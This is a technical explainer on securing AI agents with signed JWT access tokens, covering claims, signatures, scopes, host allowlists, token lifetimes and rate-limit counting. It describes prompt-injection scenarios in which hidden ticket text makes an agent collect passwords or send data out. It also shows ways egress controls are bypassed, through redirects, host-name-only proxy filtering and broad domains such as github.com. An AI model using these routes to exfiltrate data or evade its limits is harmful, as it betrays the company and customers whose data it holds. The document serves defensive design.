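# Signed access tokens for AI agents: request quotas, scope limits and exposed signing keys

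## What a signed access token is and how a changed payload is detected

An access token is data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. A signed access token also carries a signature, a value that the token's maker computes from the rest of the token with a secret key. The service can use the signature to detect any later change to the contents. The most common format for such tokens is the JWT (JSON Web Token), and the usual framework for issuing them is OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program obtain limited access to another. Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026) dates OAuth 2.0 to 2012, the JWT format to 2015 and a standard profile that joins the two to 2021.

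An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools and services. It can use the same tokens as any other program but needs them more, because a limit written into its instructions, such as "make at most 600 requests an hour", may not hold. The model may fail to follow the limit, or an outsider may override it through prompt injection, which is placing text in material the agent reads to make it act for someone else. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, treat such limits as soft guard rails that an injected prompt can defeat, and propose signed tokens that services check outside the model. As long as the agent cannot access the signing key, nothing it reads can enable it to sign a token with a different limit.

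### One request, from issue to answer

Take a company whose support tickets sit on two servers. Its agent, agent-17, reads them each morning and writes summaries. A single read goes like this:

1. Agent-17 identifies itself to the issuer, the service that decides what a token permits and signs it (or has a separate key service sign it).
2. The issuer looks up the company's policy for agent-17, writes the permissions into a token as claims, signs the token and returns it. A claim is one named statement inside a token, such as its expiry time.
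3. The agent requests a ticket from one of the two servers. The token travels with the request, in an HTTP header called Authorization, after the word "Bearer".
4. A verifier checks the token before it allows the request. Here the verifier is a gateway that stands in front of both servers. It tests the signature first and then compares the request with the claims.
5. If everything holds, the gateway passes the request on and the ticket comes back. Otherwise the agent receives an error, and the ticket server never sees the request.

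OAuth documents call the issuer the authorization server and the agent the client. The verifier is usually the resource server.

In step 4, the gateway checks the signature with a verification key it already holds, so it does not need to contact the issuer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents a working system of this kind for its coding agent, Claude Code, when customers run it on their own machines. Every session receives a signed JWT. Anthropic publishes the verification keys at a public address, and the customer's internal services fetch them, keep a copy for about five minutes and check tokens themselves. This saves a network call on each request, but a token will keep passing the check until it expires, whatever happens to the session.

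### The example token

Agent-17 may read support tickets at two named hosts, 600 times an hour, from 09:00 to 13:00. With 7 October 2026 as the date and UTC as the time zone, the payload of its token, the part that holds the claims, looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "issuer.example.com",
  "sub": "agent-17",
  "client_id": "agent-17",
  "aud": "gateway.example.com",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "allowed_hosts": ["tickets-eu.example.com",
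                    "tickets-us.example.com"],
  "max_requests_per_hour": 600,
  "iat": 1791363300,
  "nbf": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791378000,
  "jti": "tok-5f21"
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text format for names and values. JWTs give times as seconds since the start of 1970, UTC.

| Claim | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The service that issued the token |
| sub (subject) | The agent to which the permissions apply |
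| client_id | The program that asked for the token; here, the same agent |
| aud (audience) | The service for which the token is meant; any other service must refuse it |
| scope | The operations and resources permitted: reading tickets, and no writing or deleting |
| allowed_hosts | The two servers that the agent may reach through the gateway |
| max_requests_per_hour | The quota, the number of requests permitted in a stated period |
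| iat (issued at) | 08:55, when the issuer made the token |
| nbf (not before) | 09:00, the first moment at which the token works |
| exp (expiration) | 13:00, the moment from which it no longer works |
| jti (JWT ID) | A unique identifier for this one token, useful for counting requests and reading logs |

Seven of these names (iss, sub, aud, exp, nbf, iat and jti) come from *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), the standard that defines the format. All seven are optional in the standard, and each application decides which it requires. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* defines a stricter profile for access tokens so that issuers and services from different vendors can work together. The scope claim's present form, a space-separated string, follows that profile, as does the inclusion of client_id and iat.

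The claims for the hosts and the quota have no such backing. The JWT standard lets an issuer and a verifier agree on private claim names, with the warning that someone else may use the same name for something different. The closest published model, *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), proposes giving an agent's token a list called domains_allowed and a number called max_requests_per_hour. The example uses Cruz's name for the number but its own name for the host list, because domains_allowed also admits every subdomain of an entry, whereas agent-17 may reach exactly two machines. Cruz submitted the draft as an individual, and it expired in August 2026 without a working group's support. A company that writes such claims today therefore has to define their meaning itself and make sure that its verifiers implement the definition.

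### How a JWT is built

In front of the payload stands a header, a second and much smaller JSON object that describes the signature. For agent-17 it would be:

```
{"typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "ES256", "kid": "key-2026-10"}
```

The typ value marks the token as a JWT access token, alg names the signature algorithm, and kid identifies the key, so a verifier with several keys can pick the right one.

Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, specify how to turn the two objects into a token. The issuer encodes the header, encodes the payload, joins the two with a period, signs the joined string and appends the encoded signature after another period. In symbols, where || means "followed by":

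```
signing input = BASE64URL(header) || "." || BASE64URL(payload)
token         = signing input || "." || BASE64URL(signature)
```

Base64url encodes any sequence of bytes using 64 characters that are safe in web addresses and HTTP headers: letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore. Every three bytes become four characters.

The same standard publishes worked examples with their keys, so that programmers can test their software against known answers. One of them has a header that names the algorithm HS256 and a payload with three claims: an issuer called "joe", an expiry time of 1300819380, and a claim marking the subject as "root", the traditional name for an all-powerful user. This is the finished token, broken over several lines for display:

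```
eyJ0eXAiOiJKV1QiLA0KICJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiJ9
.
eyJpc3MiOiJqb2UiLA0KICJleHAiOjEzMDA4MTkzODAsDQogImh0dHA6Ly9leGFt
cGxlLmNvbS9pc19yb290Ijp0cnVlfQ
.
dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
```

The signature covers the exact encoded text. The published header contains a line break and a space between its two entries, and these characters are signed too. A verifier therefore has to check the signature against the string it received. If it decoded the JSON, tidied the spacing and encoded it again, a valid token would fail.

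Encoding does not keep the payload secret, because anyone can decode it without a key. For example, any base64 tool decodes the first sixteen characters of the payload above, eyJpc3MiOiJqb2Ui, to {"iss":"joe". Anyone who sees agent-17's token, for instance in a log file, can read which hosts the agent may reach, how often and until when. Jones and colleagues say the simplest way to protect private information is to leave it out of the payload. The alternatives are to encrypt the token, for which a separate standard exists, or to send it only over encrypted connections to a party whose identity the sender has checked. An encrypted connection protects the token in transit but not a copy in a log.

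### Shared secrets and key pairs

The published token uses HS256, short for HMAC with SHA-256. SHA-256 is a hash function that turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, and even a tiny change to the input produces an unrelated result. HMAC mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can compute the result for a given text. The issuer runs the signing input and the key through HMAC to get a 32-byte signature, which is encoded as the 43 characters on the last line of the token. To check the signature, the verifier repeats the calculation with the same key and checks that the result matches exactly.

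Under HS256, the verifier therefore needs the same key that the issuer signs with, so anyone who can check a token can also create one. In other schemes, the issuer generates a mathematically linked pair of keys. It signs with the private key and publishes the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The two common choices are ES256, which uses elliptic curves, and RS256, which uses the older RSA method. Both first hash the signing input with SHA-256. The verifier cannot recompute the signature without the private key, so it passes the public key, the signature and the signing input to a function that returns whether the signature is valid.

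| | HS256 | ES256 | RS256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Shared secret | Private key | Private key |
| Verification key | The same secret | Public key | Public key |
| Who can create tokens that verify | The issuer and every verifier | Holders of the private key | Holders of the private key |
| Size of the signature in the published examples | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 256 bytes |
| Support in JWT software | Mandatory | Recommended | Recommended |

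Suppose the company drops its gateway and lets each of the two ticket servers check tokens itself. Under HS256, both servers must hold the secret key, so an intruder who breaks into either one can issue tokens for any agent, with any scope and any quota. Under ES256, the intruder would find only the public key, which anyone can download and which can't be used to sign tokens.

A shared-secret signature is also weaker evidence. Jones and colleagues point out that it shows only that one of the parties who know the key produced the message, so it cannot prove the origin to a third party. If an investigator finds a token for 60,000 requests in the log of an HS256 system, and the signature is valid, the investigator cannot tell from the signature whether the issuer or one of the ticket servers made the token. A single program that issues and checks its own tokens loses little by using HS256. When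 a separate machine checks them, a key pair is the better choice. Anthropic signs its session tokens with ES256, which uses a key pair, and so does the running example.

### Changing 600 to 60,000

Agent-17, or anyone else with a copy of its token, can edit the text. The holder splits the token at the periods, decodes the middle part, changes 600 to 60000 and encodes the result again. On its own, 600 encodes to NjAw and 60000 to NjAwMDA. Inside a longer payload, the encoded characters also depend on the neighbouring text, but they still change. The holder then puts the new payload between the old header and the old signature and sends the request.

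The gateway passes the public key, the original signature and the changed signing input to the ES256 verification function. The check fails because the issuer never signed that input.

The published HS256 token has an expiry time of 1300819380, which falls in March 2011. Replacing the leading 1 with a 2 would extend the expiry to November 2042 and change only one letter of the encoded payload, turning the group OjEz into OjIz. A verifier that recomputes the HMAC over the altered text gets 32 bytes unrelated to the ones it received, and the chance that they match by accident is one in 2 to the power of 256.

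The agent holding the token could try to sign it again, but a valid ES256 signature requires the issuer's private key, which the agent does not have. A signature made with the agent's own key fails because the gateway checks it against the issuer's key. Editing the header also invalidates the original signature, which covers both the header and the payload. If the agent changes kid to point to a different key, the gateway checks the old signature with that key and the check fails. The remaining option is to find a verifier with a faulty check, such as one that accepts a token whose header declares that it has no signature.

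The JWT standard requires the application to reject a token that fails the check. The check only passes or fails the token, so the gateway cannot tell which character changed or recover the original 600. Agent-17 gets an error and no ticket, even for a request that its real token would have covered.

### What a valid signature proves

A successful check shows that someone able to use the signing key signed exactly these bytes. It shows that the issuer granted the permission only if two other conditions hold. The verification key must belong to the issuer, so the verifier has to get it through a channel that authenticates its source. The issuer must also be the only one able to use the signing key, because signatures made with a stolen key pass the same check.

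The signature does not show who is presenting the token. The word "Bearer" in the request header means that the token works for anyone who holds a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession can use without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key, and it requires protection against disclosure in storage and in transport. The sub claim in the example reads "agent-17" no matter which program sends it. Anthropic says that a valid Claude Code session token proves that Anthropic issued it for a particular session in a particular environment, and how that session came about, but not which process on the machine is presenting it. The token is stored in an environment variable, a named value that programs in the session can read, so any code that Claude runs and any tool that the session starts can read and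 use it. This exposure is routine for an agent, since most of its work is running code and starting tools.

A signature also doesn't show that the limit is correct. If an administrator types 60000 into the policy instead of 600, the issuer signs 60000 and every verifier accepts it. The signature check would reject the same number if someone had changed the limit after the token was signed.

Checking a token's signature does not enforce its quota. The JWT standard requires software to ignore any claim it does not understand, unless the application requires otherwise. An ordinary JWT library does not recognize max_requests_per_hour, so it checks the signature and usually the times, reports success and returns the quota as data. According to Cruz, the service must count the requests made under each token and answer with HTTP status 429, "too many requests", once the count passes the limit. Without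 that counter, agent-17's 601st request of the hour succeeds even though its authentic token permits only 600.

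## Writing the limits: scope, permitted domains and time windows

The limits on scope, hosts and hours, like the quota, need code that compares each request with the token's claims. In the running example, the gateway makes all these comparisons. Larger systems often split them between an API gateway, the service behind it and a proxy for outgoing traffic, so anyone writing a limit must know which component will read it.

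### What a scope string leaves open

The scope claim holds one or more short words with spaces between them. Agent-17's token has a single word:

```
"scope": "tickets:read"
```

The word has no built-in meaning. The company decides which operations it covers, and the gateway needs a table that gives the required scope for each operation:

| Request | Required scope |
|---|---|
| GET /tickets (list tickets) | tickets:read |
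| GET /tickets/8841 (fetch one ticket) | tickets:read |
| POST /tickets/8841/replies (answer a customer) | tickets:write |
| DELETE /tickets/8841 | tickets:delete |

If a request has no row in the table, the gateway should refuse it. Otherwise, a developer who adds an export function immediately opens it to every agent. The gateway also has to compare whole scope names. A check that only searches the claim for "tickets:read" would also accept a token for "tickets:read-subjects", a narrower permission. Whoever fills in the table should not rely on the HTTP method alone and count every GET as harmless. Even a request that only fetches a URL can change data on some sites, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, a guide to running agents in the company's cloud.

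Even with a correct table, the scope "tickets:read" is broad. Agent-17 needs only the subject lines and messages of open tickets to write its summaries, but this scope also lets it read tickets from years ago, attachments, customers' phone numbers and internal staff notes. The company could define narrower scopes, but each distinction multiplies the number needed. Two ticket states, four kinds of data and two servers already require sixteen scopes for reading alone.

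### The structured form

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, the standard for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests, replace the words with JSON objects. Their motivating example is a permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant, which a fixed list of words cannot express. The agent's software sends the objects to the issuer in a parameter called authorization_details, and the issuer should copy what it grants into a JWT claim of the same name. Agent-17's permission could look like this:

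```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "https://issuer.example.com/support-tickets",
    "locations": ["https://tickets-eu.example.com/",
                  "https://tickets-us.example.com/"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["subject", "messages"],
    "ticket_status": ["open"]
  }
]
```

Only the type field is mandatory. It identifies the kind of permission and determines which other fields may appear. The standard also defines locations, actions, datatypes, identifier (for a specific resource) and privileges for general use. The company added its own ticket_status field, which the standard allows.

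| Agent-17 asks for | With tickets:read | With the structured form |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of an open ticket | Allowed | Allowed |
| Messages of a ticket closed in 2023 | Allowed | Refused |
| An attachment to an open ticket | Allowed | Refused |
| Permission to reply to a customer | Refused | Refused |

A single object grants every combination of the values it lists. An object with the actions "read" and "write" and the datatypes "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations, including writing to contacts. To grant only reading contacts and writing photos, the client has to send two objects, one for each pair. People who write these permissions by hand can easily miss this, because the lists look like an inventory of what the agent needs.

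A missing field can also widen a permission. In one of the standard's examples, an object with a type and a location but no actions is a request for every approved action at that location. Similarly, in Cruz's draft for agent tokens, an action with an empty list of constraints has no rate limit, domain restriction or time window. The company can prevent this by making actions, datatypes and ticket_status required fields of its type.

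The issuer must reject an `authorization_details` object that has an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field. If a programmer types "datatype" instead of "datatypes", the issuer returns an error instead of a token. But this check protects only the request to the issuer. A verifier that does not support `authorization_details` ignores the claim, as JWT software normally does with unrecognized claims, and enforces none of it.

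Finer limits can also depend on information the gateway doesn't have. A request's path shows that agent-17 is requesting ticket 8841, but the ticket's status is stored on the ticket server. The gateway can either pass the verified permission to the server, which then applies it, or look up the ticket first. If the company does neither, the ticket_status limit isn't enforced.

The structured form has other drawbacks. Lodderstedt and colleagues define no general way to decide whether one permission is narrower than another, because the answer depends on what each type means, and "write" may include "read" in one service but not in another. They also require exact string comparison, so "https://tickets-eu.example.com" without the final slash does not match the entry above. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard gives clients no description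 of the available types, so they have to learn the fields from documentation or private agreement. Zehavi proposes a machine-readable description. The structured form also makes the token larger. Common web servers accept about 8 kilobytes in the Authorization header, and Cruz recommends a warning at 4 kilobytes.

A scope string is enough for a service with a handful of operations and one kind of data. The structured form is more useful when some records or fields are much more sensitive than others. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that a single service use only one of the two forms. If a token carries both the scope "tickets:read" and a structured object that grants narrower access, an old server that reads only the scope will give the agent the broader permission.

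### Who may accept the token, and where the agent may connect

The aud and allowed_hosts claims in agent-17's token both contain host names, but they block different requests. If the agent sends its token to the company's payroll service, which trusts the same issuer, the service rejects the token because aud contains gateway.example.com rather than the payroll service's own name. This check doesn't use allowed_hosts.

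Suppose that text hidden in a ticket causes the agent to send customer messages to files.example.net. That server belongs to a stranger and accepts the data without any token, so aud can't stop the transfer. Only a component between the agent and the internet can prevent the connection, usually an outbound proxy, which is a server that relays the agent's outgoing connections and checks each destination against the list of permitted domains.

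The gateway in the example can check only the requests sent to it. If agent-17's machine can also open connections that bypass the gateway, allowed_hosts limits only which ticket server the agent reaches through the gateway. To apply the list to all of the machine's internet traffic, the company has to send that traffic through a proxy that reads the claim, and use a firewall to block every other route.

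The usual mistake with aud is to leave it out or to give every service in the company the same value. Either way, a token for the ticket service may also work at payroll. The JWT standard makes the claim optional and lets the application decide how to interpret its values, so the company has to require it and give each verifier its own exact name. The client can help by telling the issuer which service it wants to call, using a request parameter called a resource indicator. Kumar (2026), in a draft on AI agents, includes this parameter in a stricter profile of OAuth. He considers such a profile sufficient for agents and sees no need to replace OAuth.

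Host lists more often fail because some traffic bypasses them. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, which covers hosted Claude Code sessions, describes a network level called "None" that blocks outgoing connections from the session's own network but still lets Claude Code reach the Anthropic API. The setting also doesn't apply to GitHub operations, which go through a separate proxy, or to traffic from connectors (links to outside tools), which goes through Anthropic's servers. A reviewer therefore needs a list of every channel out of the system and the component that controls each one.

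### Matching host names

The same entry in a list of permitted domains can cover different hosts in different systems. Anthropic's cloud environments treat a bare name as exactly one host, as do the container company Docker's rules for agent sandboxes (Docker's *Policies*). Cruz uses suffix matching, in which a bare name also covers all its subdomains.

| Entry | Host requested | Anthropic, Docker | Cruz |
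|---|---|---|---|
| example.com | example.com | Match | Match |
| example.com | www.example.com | No match | Match |
| *.example.com | www.example.com | Match | Form not defined |
| *.example.com | example.com | No match | Form not defined |

Copying a list unchanged from one system to another can widen it if the second system interprets the entries more broadly. With suffix matching, a careless check for "example.com" also accepts "badexample.com", a different domain that anyone could register. The proxy has to accept only the exact name or a name that ends in ".example.com", including the leading dot. A suffix or wildcard entry also covers hosts that do not exist yet, such as a customer forum that the marketing department sets up next year, so exact names are the better choice for two known machines.

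Redirects can lead the agent to a host outside the list. A web server may answer a request with a different address, which most HTTP software then requests automatically. If only the agent's own software checks the list, and it checks only the first address, a redirect can take the agent to any host. A proxy that handles each connection also checks the new destination. The gateway should not follow redirects itself, because the second request would bypass the check. The agent's software also should not send the Authorization header to a new host, because that host would receive a working copy of the token.

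Redirects can also lead administrators to add more hosts. A file download from GitHub, for example, may start at github.com and end at a separate storage host. Anthropic's allow_package_managers setting allows both hosts, along with the usual sources of software packages. It covers 36 hosts in all, and Anthropic maintains the list and can change it.

Many of those hosts store what people upload. An agent that can reach github.com and has an account there can put a customer's messages in a public repository, and the proxy detects only a connection to a permitted host. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that broad domains such as github.com can be used to take data out. That tool's proxy also filters by the host name that the client supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so a program may name a permitted host and reach another one behind the same provider. Anthropic's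 remedy is a proxy that decrypts and inspects connections, but that proxy still needs a rule to distinguish wanted uploads from unwanted ones. Docker warns that permission for such a domain covers all of its content, including what users have put there. An agent that reads this content may also come across injected instructions.

### The proxy token of Anthropic's Managed Agents

A published example shows how such a list looks in practice. Managed Agents is an Anthropic service that runs customers' agents in the company's cloud, each session in its own sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. In April 2026 the security company Pluto Security (2026) created a session with one permitted host, api.github.com, and decoded the signed token that the sandbox presents to its outbound proxy. These are the claims that matter here, with the host list shortened:

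```
"iss": "anthropic-egress-control",
"iat": 1775915748,
"exp": 1775930148,
"allowed_hosts": "api.github.com,api.anthropic.com, ..."
```

The issuer made the token on 11 April 2026 at 13:55:48 UTC, and it expired exactly four hours (14,400 seconds) later. The token had no nbf ("not before") claim, so it worked at once. It also had no aud ("audience") claim, which does little harm if the proxy is the only service that trusts this issuer, but would become a fault as soon as a second service trusted it.

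The host list had seven entries, six more than the customer had configured. Pluto Security found that the extra hosts were api.anthropic.com, api-staging.anthropic.com, statsig.anthropic.com, statsig.com, sentry.io and artifactory.infra.ant.dev, and inferred that they handle API calls, feature switches, error reports and software packages. None of the six appeared in the configuration that Anthropic's API returned to the customer. Pluto Security later wrote that the additions were expected, since the sandbox has to communicate with Anthropic's own systems, but advised customers to include them in their risk assessment and compliance documents.

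Anthropic now documents two settings that add hosts to a customer's list, one for package managers and one for MCP servers, which provide tools to an agent. According to the documentation, no hosts are allowed if the list is empty and neither setting is on. The documentation doesn't mention the six hosts. Either Anthropic has removed them since April or the documentation describes only the part of the list that customers control. A customer can find out which by decoding a current token.

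The documentation also describes two built-in tools, web_search and web_fetch, that run on Anthropic's servers, so their requests do not pass through the sandbox's proxy. In an environment with limited networking, the customer's list of allowed hosts still applies to them. Fetching from any other host returns an error, and searches omit results from other hosts. But adding a host for these tools also gives all code in the sandbox access to it. If a customer allows a news site so that the agent can read it through web_fetch, the agent's scripts can also send data there.

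The company with agent-17 should test the issued token as well as the configuration. An automatic test can request a token, decode it and compare the hosts with the approved list. It should also check the list's format, because Anthropic's token uses a single comma-separated string, while the running example uses a JSON array. A program that only checks whether the string contains the requested name would accept github.com because it is part of api.github.com. The program has to split the string at the commas and compare whole names.

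### Start, end and clock tolerance

The time claims need no agreement about their meaning, since the JWT standard defines them. The rule is:

```
nbf <= now < exp
```

Here, now is the time on the verifier's clock. The agent gains nothing by changing the clock on its own machine.

Because clocks on different machines disagree slightly, the standard lets a verifier allow some leeway, "usually no more than a few minutes" in the wording that Authlib's *RFC7519* reproduces for users of a Python token library. The leeway extends the window at both ends:

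```
nbf - leeway <= now < exp + leeway
```

The copy of Docker's registry software that openSUSE hosts allows a leeway of 60 seconds, which would let agent-17 work from 08:59 to 13:01. Cruz recommends five minutes, which would extend that to 08:55 to 13:05. Five minutes make little difference to a four-hour token, but they double the stated lifetime of the five-minute tokens that Cruz recommends for the riskiest operations, which then work for ten minutes after they are issued. Machines that synchronize their clocks over the network rarely differ by more than a second or two, so a leeway of 30 to 60 seconds is ample for them.

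The issue time (iat) can also cause failures. If the issuer's clock runs two seconds ahead of the verifier's, a new token's iat will appear to be in the future. *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, a report about the sign-in standard OpenID Connect, notes that the standard allows leeway for exp but does not specify how to handle such an iat. A verifier that rejects it will refuse valid tokens just after they are issued, so the same leeway should apply to iat.

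Most other mistakes happen when the issuer writes the numbers. Some programming languages count time in milliseconds, and an exp of 1791378000000, read as seconds, lies more than 56,000 years in the future. A verifier can catch this by rejecting any token whose exp is further from its iat than a fixed maximum. Issuers can also make mistakes when converting local time. If "09:00 to 13:00" means office hours in Berlin, the correct values on 7 October 2026 are 07:00 and 11:00 UTC, and they become an hour later when the clocks change on 25 October. The issuer has to calculate them for each day because nbf and exp define a single interval, not a recurring one such as "every weekday morning".

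A verifier usually checks the time only when a request arrives. If the permitted window closes at 13:00, an export that starts at 12:59 may run until 13:20 unless the ticket server stops it.

### Choosing a lifetime

The example token lasts as long as the agent's working hours, but it doesn't have to. The company can have the issuer enforce the hours and give out shorter tokens within them, the last one ending at 13:00. Cruz provides a separate claim, time_window, for the permitted hours, and specifies HTTP status 401 for an expired token and 403 for a request outside the window. After a 401 the agent should fetch a new token, but after a 403 a new token would not help.

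Shorter tokens allow the company to change its mind. If an administrator removes the European server from agent-17's policy at 10:00, a four-hour token still admits it until 13:00. With 30-minute tokens, the old permission ends by 10:30 at the latest. The same arithmetic limits the use of a stolen copy. Cruz recommends these lifetimes:

| What the token permits | Recommended | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
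| Reading public data | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Reading internal data | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Low-risk writing | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| High-risk writing | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Executing or deleting | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Cruz halves the normal lifetime for bearer tokens. Agent-17 uses a bearer token to access support tickets, which are internal data, so he would let the token last 15 minutes. In the example it lasts four hours, four times the maximum for internal data. Cruz offers no measurements to support his figures, but it is sensible for tokens that can do more harm to expire sooner.

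Renewal has a price. An agent needs its next token before the old one runs out, and Cruz suggests renewing after 80 percent of the lifetime. For working hours of T minutes and a lifetime of L minutes, the number of tokens is

```
1 + (T - L) / (0.8 * L), with the fraction rounded up
```

For agent-17's four hours, this gives:

| Lifetime | Tokens issued | Time left to retry a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|
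| 240 minutes | 1 | No renewal needed |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 12 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 6 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 1 minute |

Twenty small requests in a morning add almost no load. The last column shows the more serious constraint, because an issuer that fails for two minutes would interrupt many agents with five-minute tokens and none with 15-minute ones. A thousand agents with five-minute tokens also send the issuer 250 requests a minute. If the gateway counts requests separately for each token, every renewal also restarts the quota.

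A token's lifetime should depend first on the length of the task. If the morning summary takes twelve minutes, a single 15-minute token covers it without renewal, and the agent has no permission for the rest of the morning. If agent-17 must answer questions about tickets until 13:00, 15-minute or 30-minute tokens with automatic renewal are reasonable. The program around the model should renew them, so that renewal does not depend on the model requesting it.

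### Unwanted requests inside the limits

Suppose a customer writes a ticket with a hidden instruction telling the agent to find every message that mentions a password and include it in the summary. Agent-17 obeys, reading messages of open tickets on a permitted server at 10:20, well below 600 requests an hour. The gateway allows each request, and it would be wrong to refuse, because the agent sends the same requests when it does its job properly. The requests are unwanted only because of their purpose, which is not included in them.

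Cruz tries to narrow this gap with a claim that states the task's purpose. A service must check that the claim is present and reject requests that clearly fall outside the stated purpose. He leaves finer judgments to each application, such as whether a research task could plausibly require a deletion. For agent-17, the purpose "summarize open tickets" would fit the search for passwords as well as it fits ordinary ticket reading.

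## Enforcing a request quota

A quota limits how many tickets agent-17 can read before someone notices, though it would not stop the agent from searching them for passwords. The gateway has to count the agent's requests to refuse the 601st in an hour, because agent-17 sends the same validly signed token every time.

The gateway would still need a record of past requests even if the token contained the number of requests left. Suppose the issuer signed a new token after every request, first with 599 requests left, then with 598, and so on. The agent could keep the token with 599 and present it repeatedly. To detect this, the gateway would have to remember which tokens it had already accepted.

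### Where the number comes from

The JWT standard by Jones and colleagues set up a public registry of claim names, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) maintains. In the version of 20 July 2026, the entry at_use_nbr, registered by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, resembles a quota. It gives the number of API requests for which a token can be used. This limit covers the token's whole life, so a value of 600 would allow agent-17 to make 600 requests during the morning, whereas its hourly quota allows 2,400 in that time. The registry has no claim for the number of requests per hour or any other period.

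A company that wants an hourly limit can define a private claim, as the running example does with Cruz's max_requests_per_hour. It can instead store the limit in the gateway's settings under the agent's name. An administrator can then lower the quota without waiting for old tokens to expire, but every gateway needs the same settings. The company can also issue short-lived tokens that each allow a small total, such as 150 requests, and issue no more than four an hour. The issuer then has to count tokens, and the gateway still has to count requests.

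### Fixed windows and token buckets

The simplest method is a fixed window. The gateway keeps one number for each agent and clock hour, adds one for every request, and refuses once the number passes 600:

```
n = add_one("agent-17", "2026-10-07, hour 09")
if n > 600: answer with status 429
else:       forward the request
```

The count resets to zero at 10:00, so Agent-17 can send 600 requests at 09:58 and another 600 at 10:01 without breaking the rule. If the token's start and end times also have a clock tolerance of one minute, the token works from 08:59 to 13:01. It then overlaps six clock hours instead of four, and the agent can send up to 3,600 requests instead of 2,400.

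An exact method is to store the timestamps of an agent's last 600 permitted requests and allow a new one only if the oldest is at least an hour old. Then no 60-minute period can contain more than 600 requests. The gateway has to store 600 timestamps for each agent, and the agent can still use its whole quota in the first minute.

A token bucket also limits such bursts. Its "tokens" are units of permission and have nothing to do with access tokens, so it is clearer to call them credits. The bucket holds at most b credits and gains r credits a minute. Each request uses one:

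```
credits = min(b, credits + r * minutes_since_last_update)
if credits >= 1: credits = credits - 1; forward the request
else:            answer with status 429
```

In any period of t minutes, the agent can use at most b credits already in the bucket and rt credits added during the period, so it can make at most b + rt requests. With a capacity of 50 credits and a refill of 10 a minute, the limit is 50 + 10 × 60 = 650 requests in an hour, slightly more than the 600 specified in the token. To keep every hour within 600, the company has to choose b and r so that b + 60r is at most 600. A capacity of 60 with a refill of 9 a minute gives exactly 600.

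| Method | Most requests in any 60 minutes | Most in any one minute | Stored for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock hour, 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | One number and the hour |
| Times of the last 600 requests | 600 | 600 | 600 times |
| Bucket, b = 50, r = 10 | 650 | 60 | Credits and time of last update |
| Bucket, b = 60, r = 9 | 600 | 69 | Credits and time of last update |

The bucket slows the agent down even when the agent is far below its hourly limit. If agent-17 needs 200 tickets at 09:00 and the bucket holds 50 credits, it gets 50 at once and the other 150 one every six seconds, so reading them all takes 15 minutes. An agent that works in bursts needs a larger capacity and a slower refill. The claim "600 an hour" doesn't specify either setting, so two verifiers can read the same number and enforce different limits. The company should document the method next to the definition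 of the claim.

When the gateway refuses a request, it should send the waiting time in the HTTP `Retry-After` header. For a bucket, this time is (1 - credits) / r minutes. The program around the model should wait that long before retrying, because a model that receives only an error may retry immediately.

### What to count against

If the gateway counts requests per token, as in Cruz's draft, it can use the jti claim, but every new token then starts with a full quota. With 15-minute tokens, agent-17 receives 20 in a morning. At 600 requests each, it can send 12,000 requests instead of 2,400. This can happen without an attack if the agent's software fetches a new token after any error, including status 429, because it then gets a full quota each time it reaches the limit.

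Counting by agent, using the sub claim in the example, carries the count over from one token to the next. Other systems may need a different key:

| Count against | What restarts the quota | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Token (jti) | Every new token | Tokens with a total limit, if the issuer also limits how many it issues |
| Agent (sub or client_id) | Registering another agent | An agent with its own fixed job, such as agent-17 |
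| User | Opening another account | Assistants that act for many people |
| Task | Starting another task | Stopping a single job that runs out of control |

In a token issued on behalf of a person, `sub` usually identifies the person, and `client_id` identifies the program. A gateway that counts requests only by `client_id` would make all users of an assistant share one quota, so one busy user could lock out the rest. A quota per task needs a task identifier that the issuer chooses and signs, because an agent that could name its own tasks could get a new quota at any time by starting a new task.

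A limit on a whole group can also fail to restrain any single member. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes an organization that vouches for many subscribers, only a few of whom visit a given site. A limit sized for all the subscribers would hardly affect those few, so the site has to limit each agent separately.

The gateway should verify a token's signature before counting the request, whichever identifier it uses for the count. Otherwise, anyone could send forged tokens with "agent-17" in them and use up the real agent's quota. The quota also depends on the signing key staying secret, because someone who has the key can evade the quota by putting a new identifier in every token.

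### Concurrent requests and several gateways

Agents often send many requests at once. If the count is 599 and 50 requests arrive together, a gateway that reads the count, compares it and writes the new value in separate steps may read 599 for all 50 requests before it updates the count. It then lets all 50 through, and the agent reaches 649 requests while the stored count may still be only 600. The gateway can prevent this by adding one and returning the result in a single step that nothing can interrupt, as add_one must do in the fixed-window example. One request then receives 600, and the other 49 receive higher numbers and fail. With a bucket, the refill, comparison and subtraction must together form one such step.

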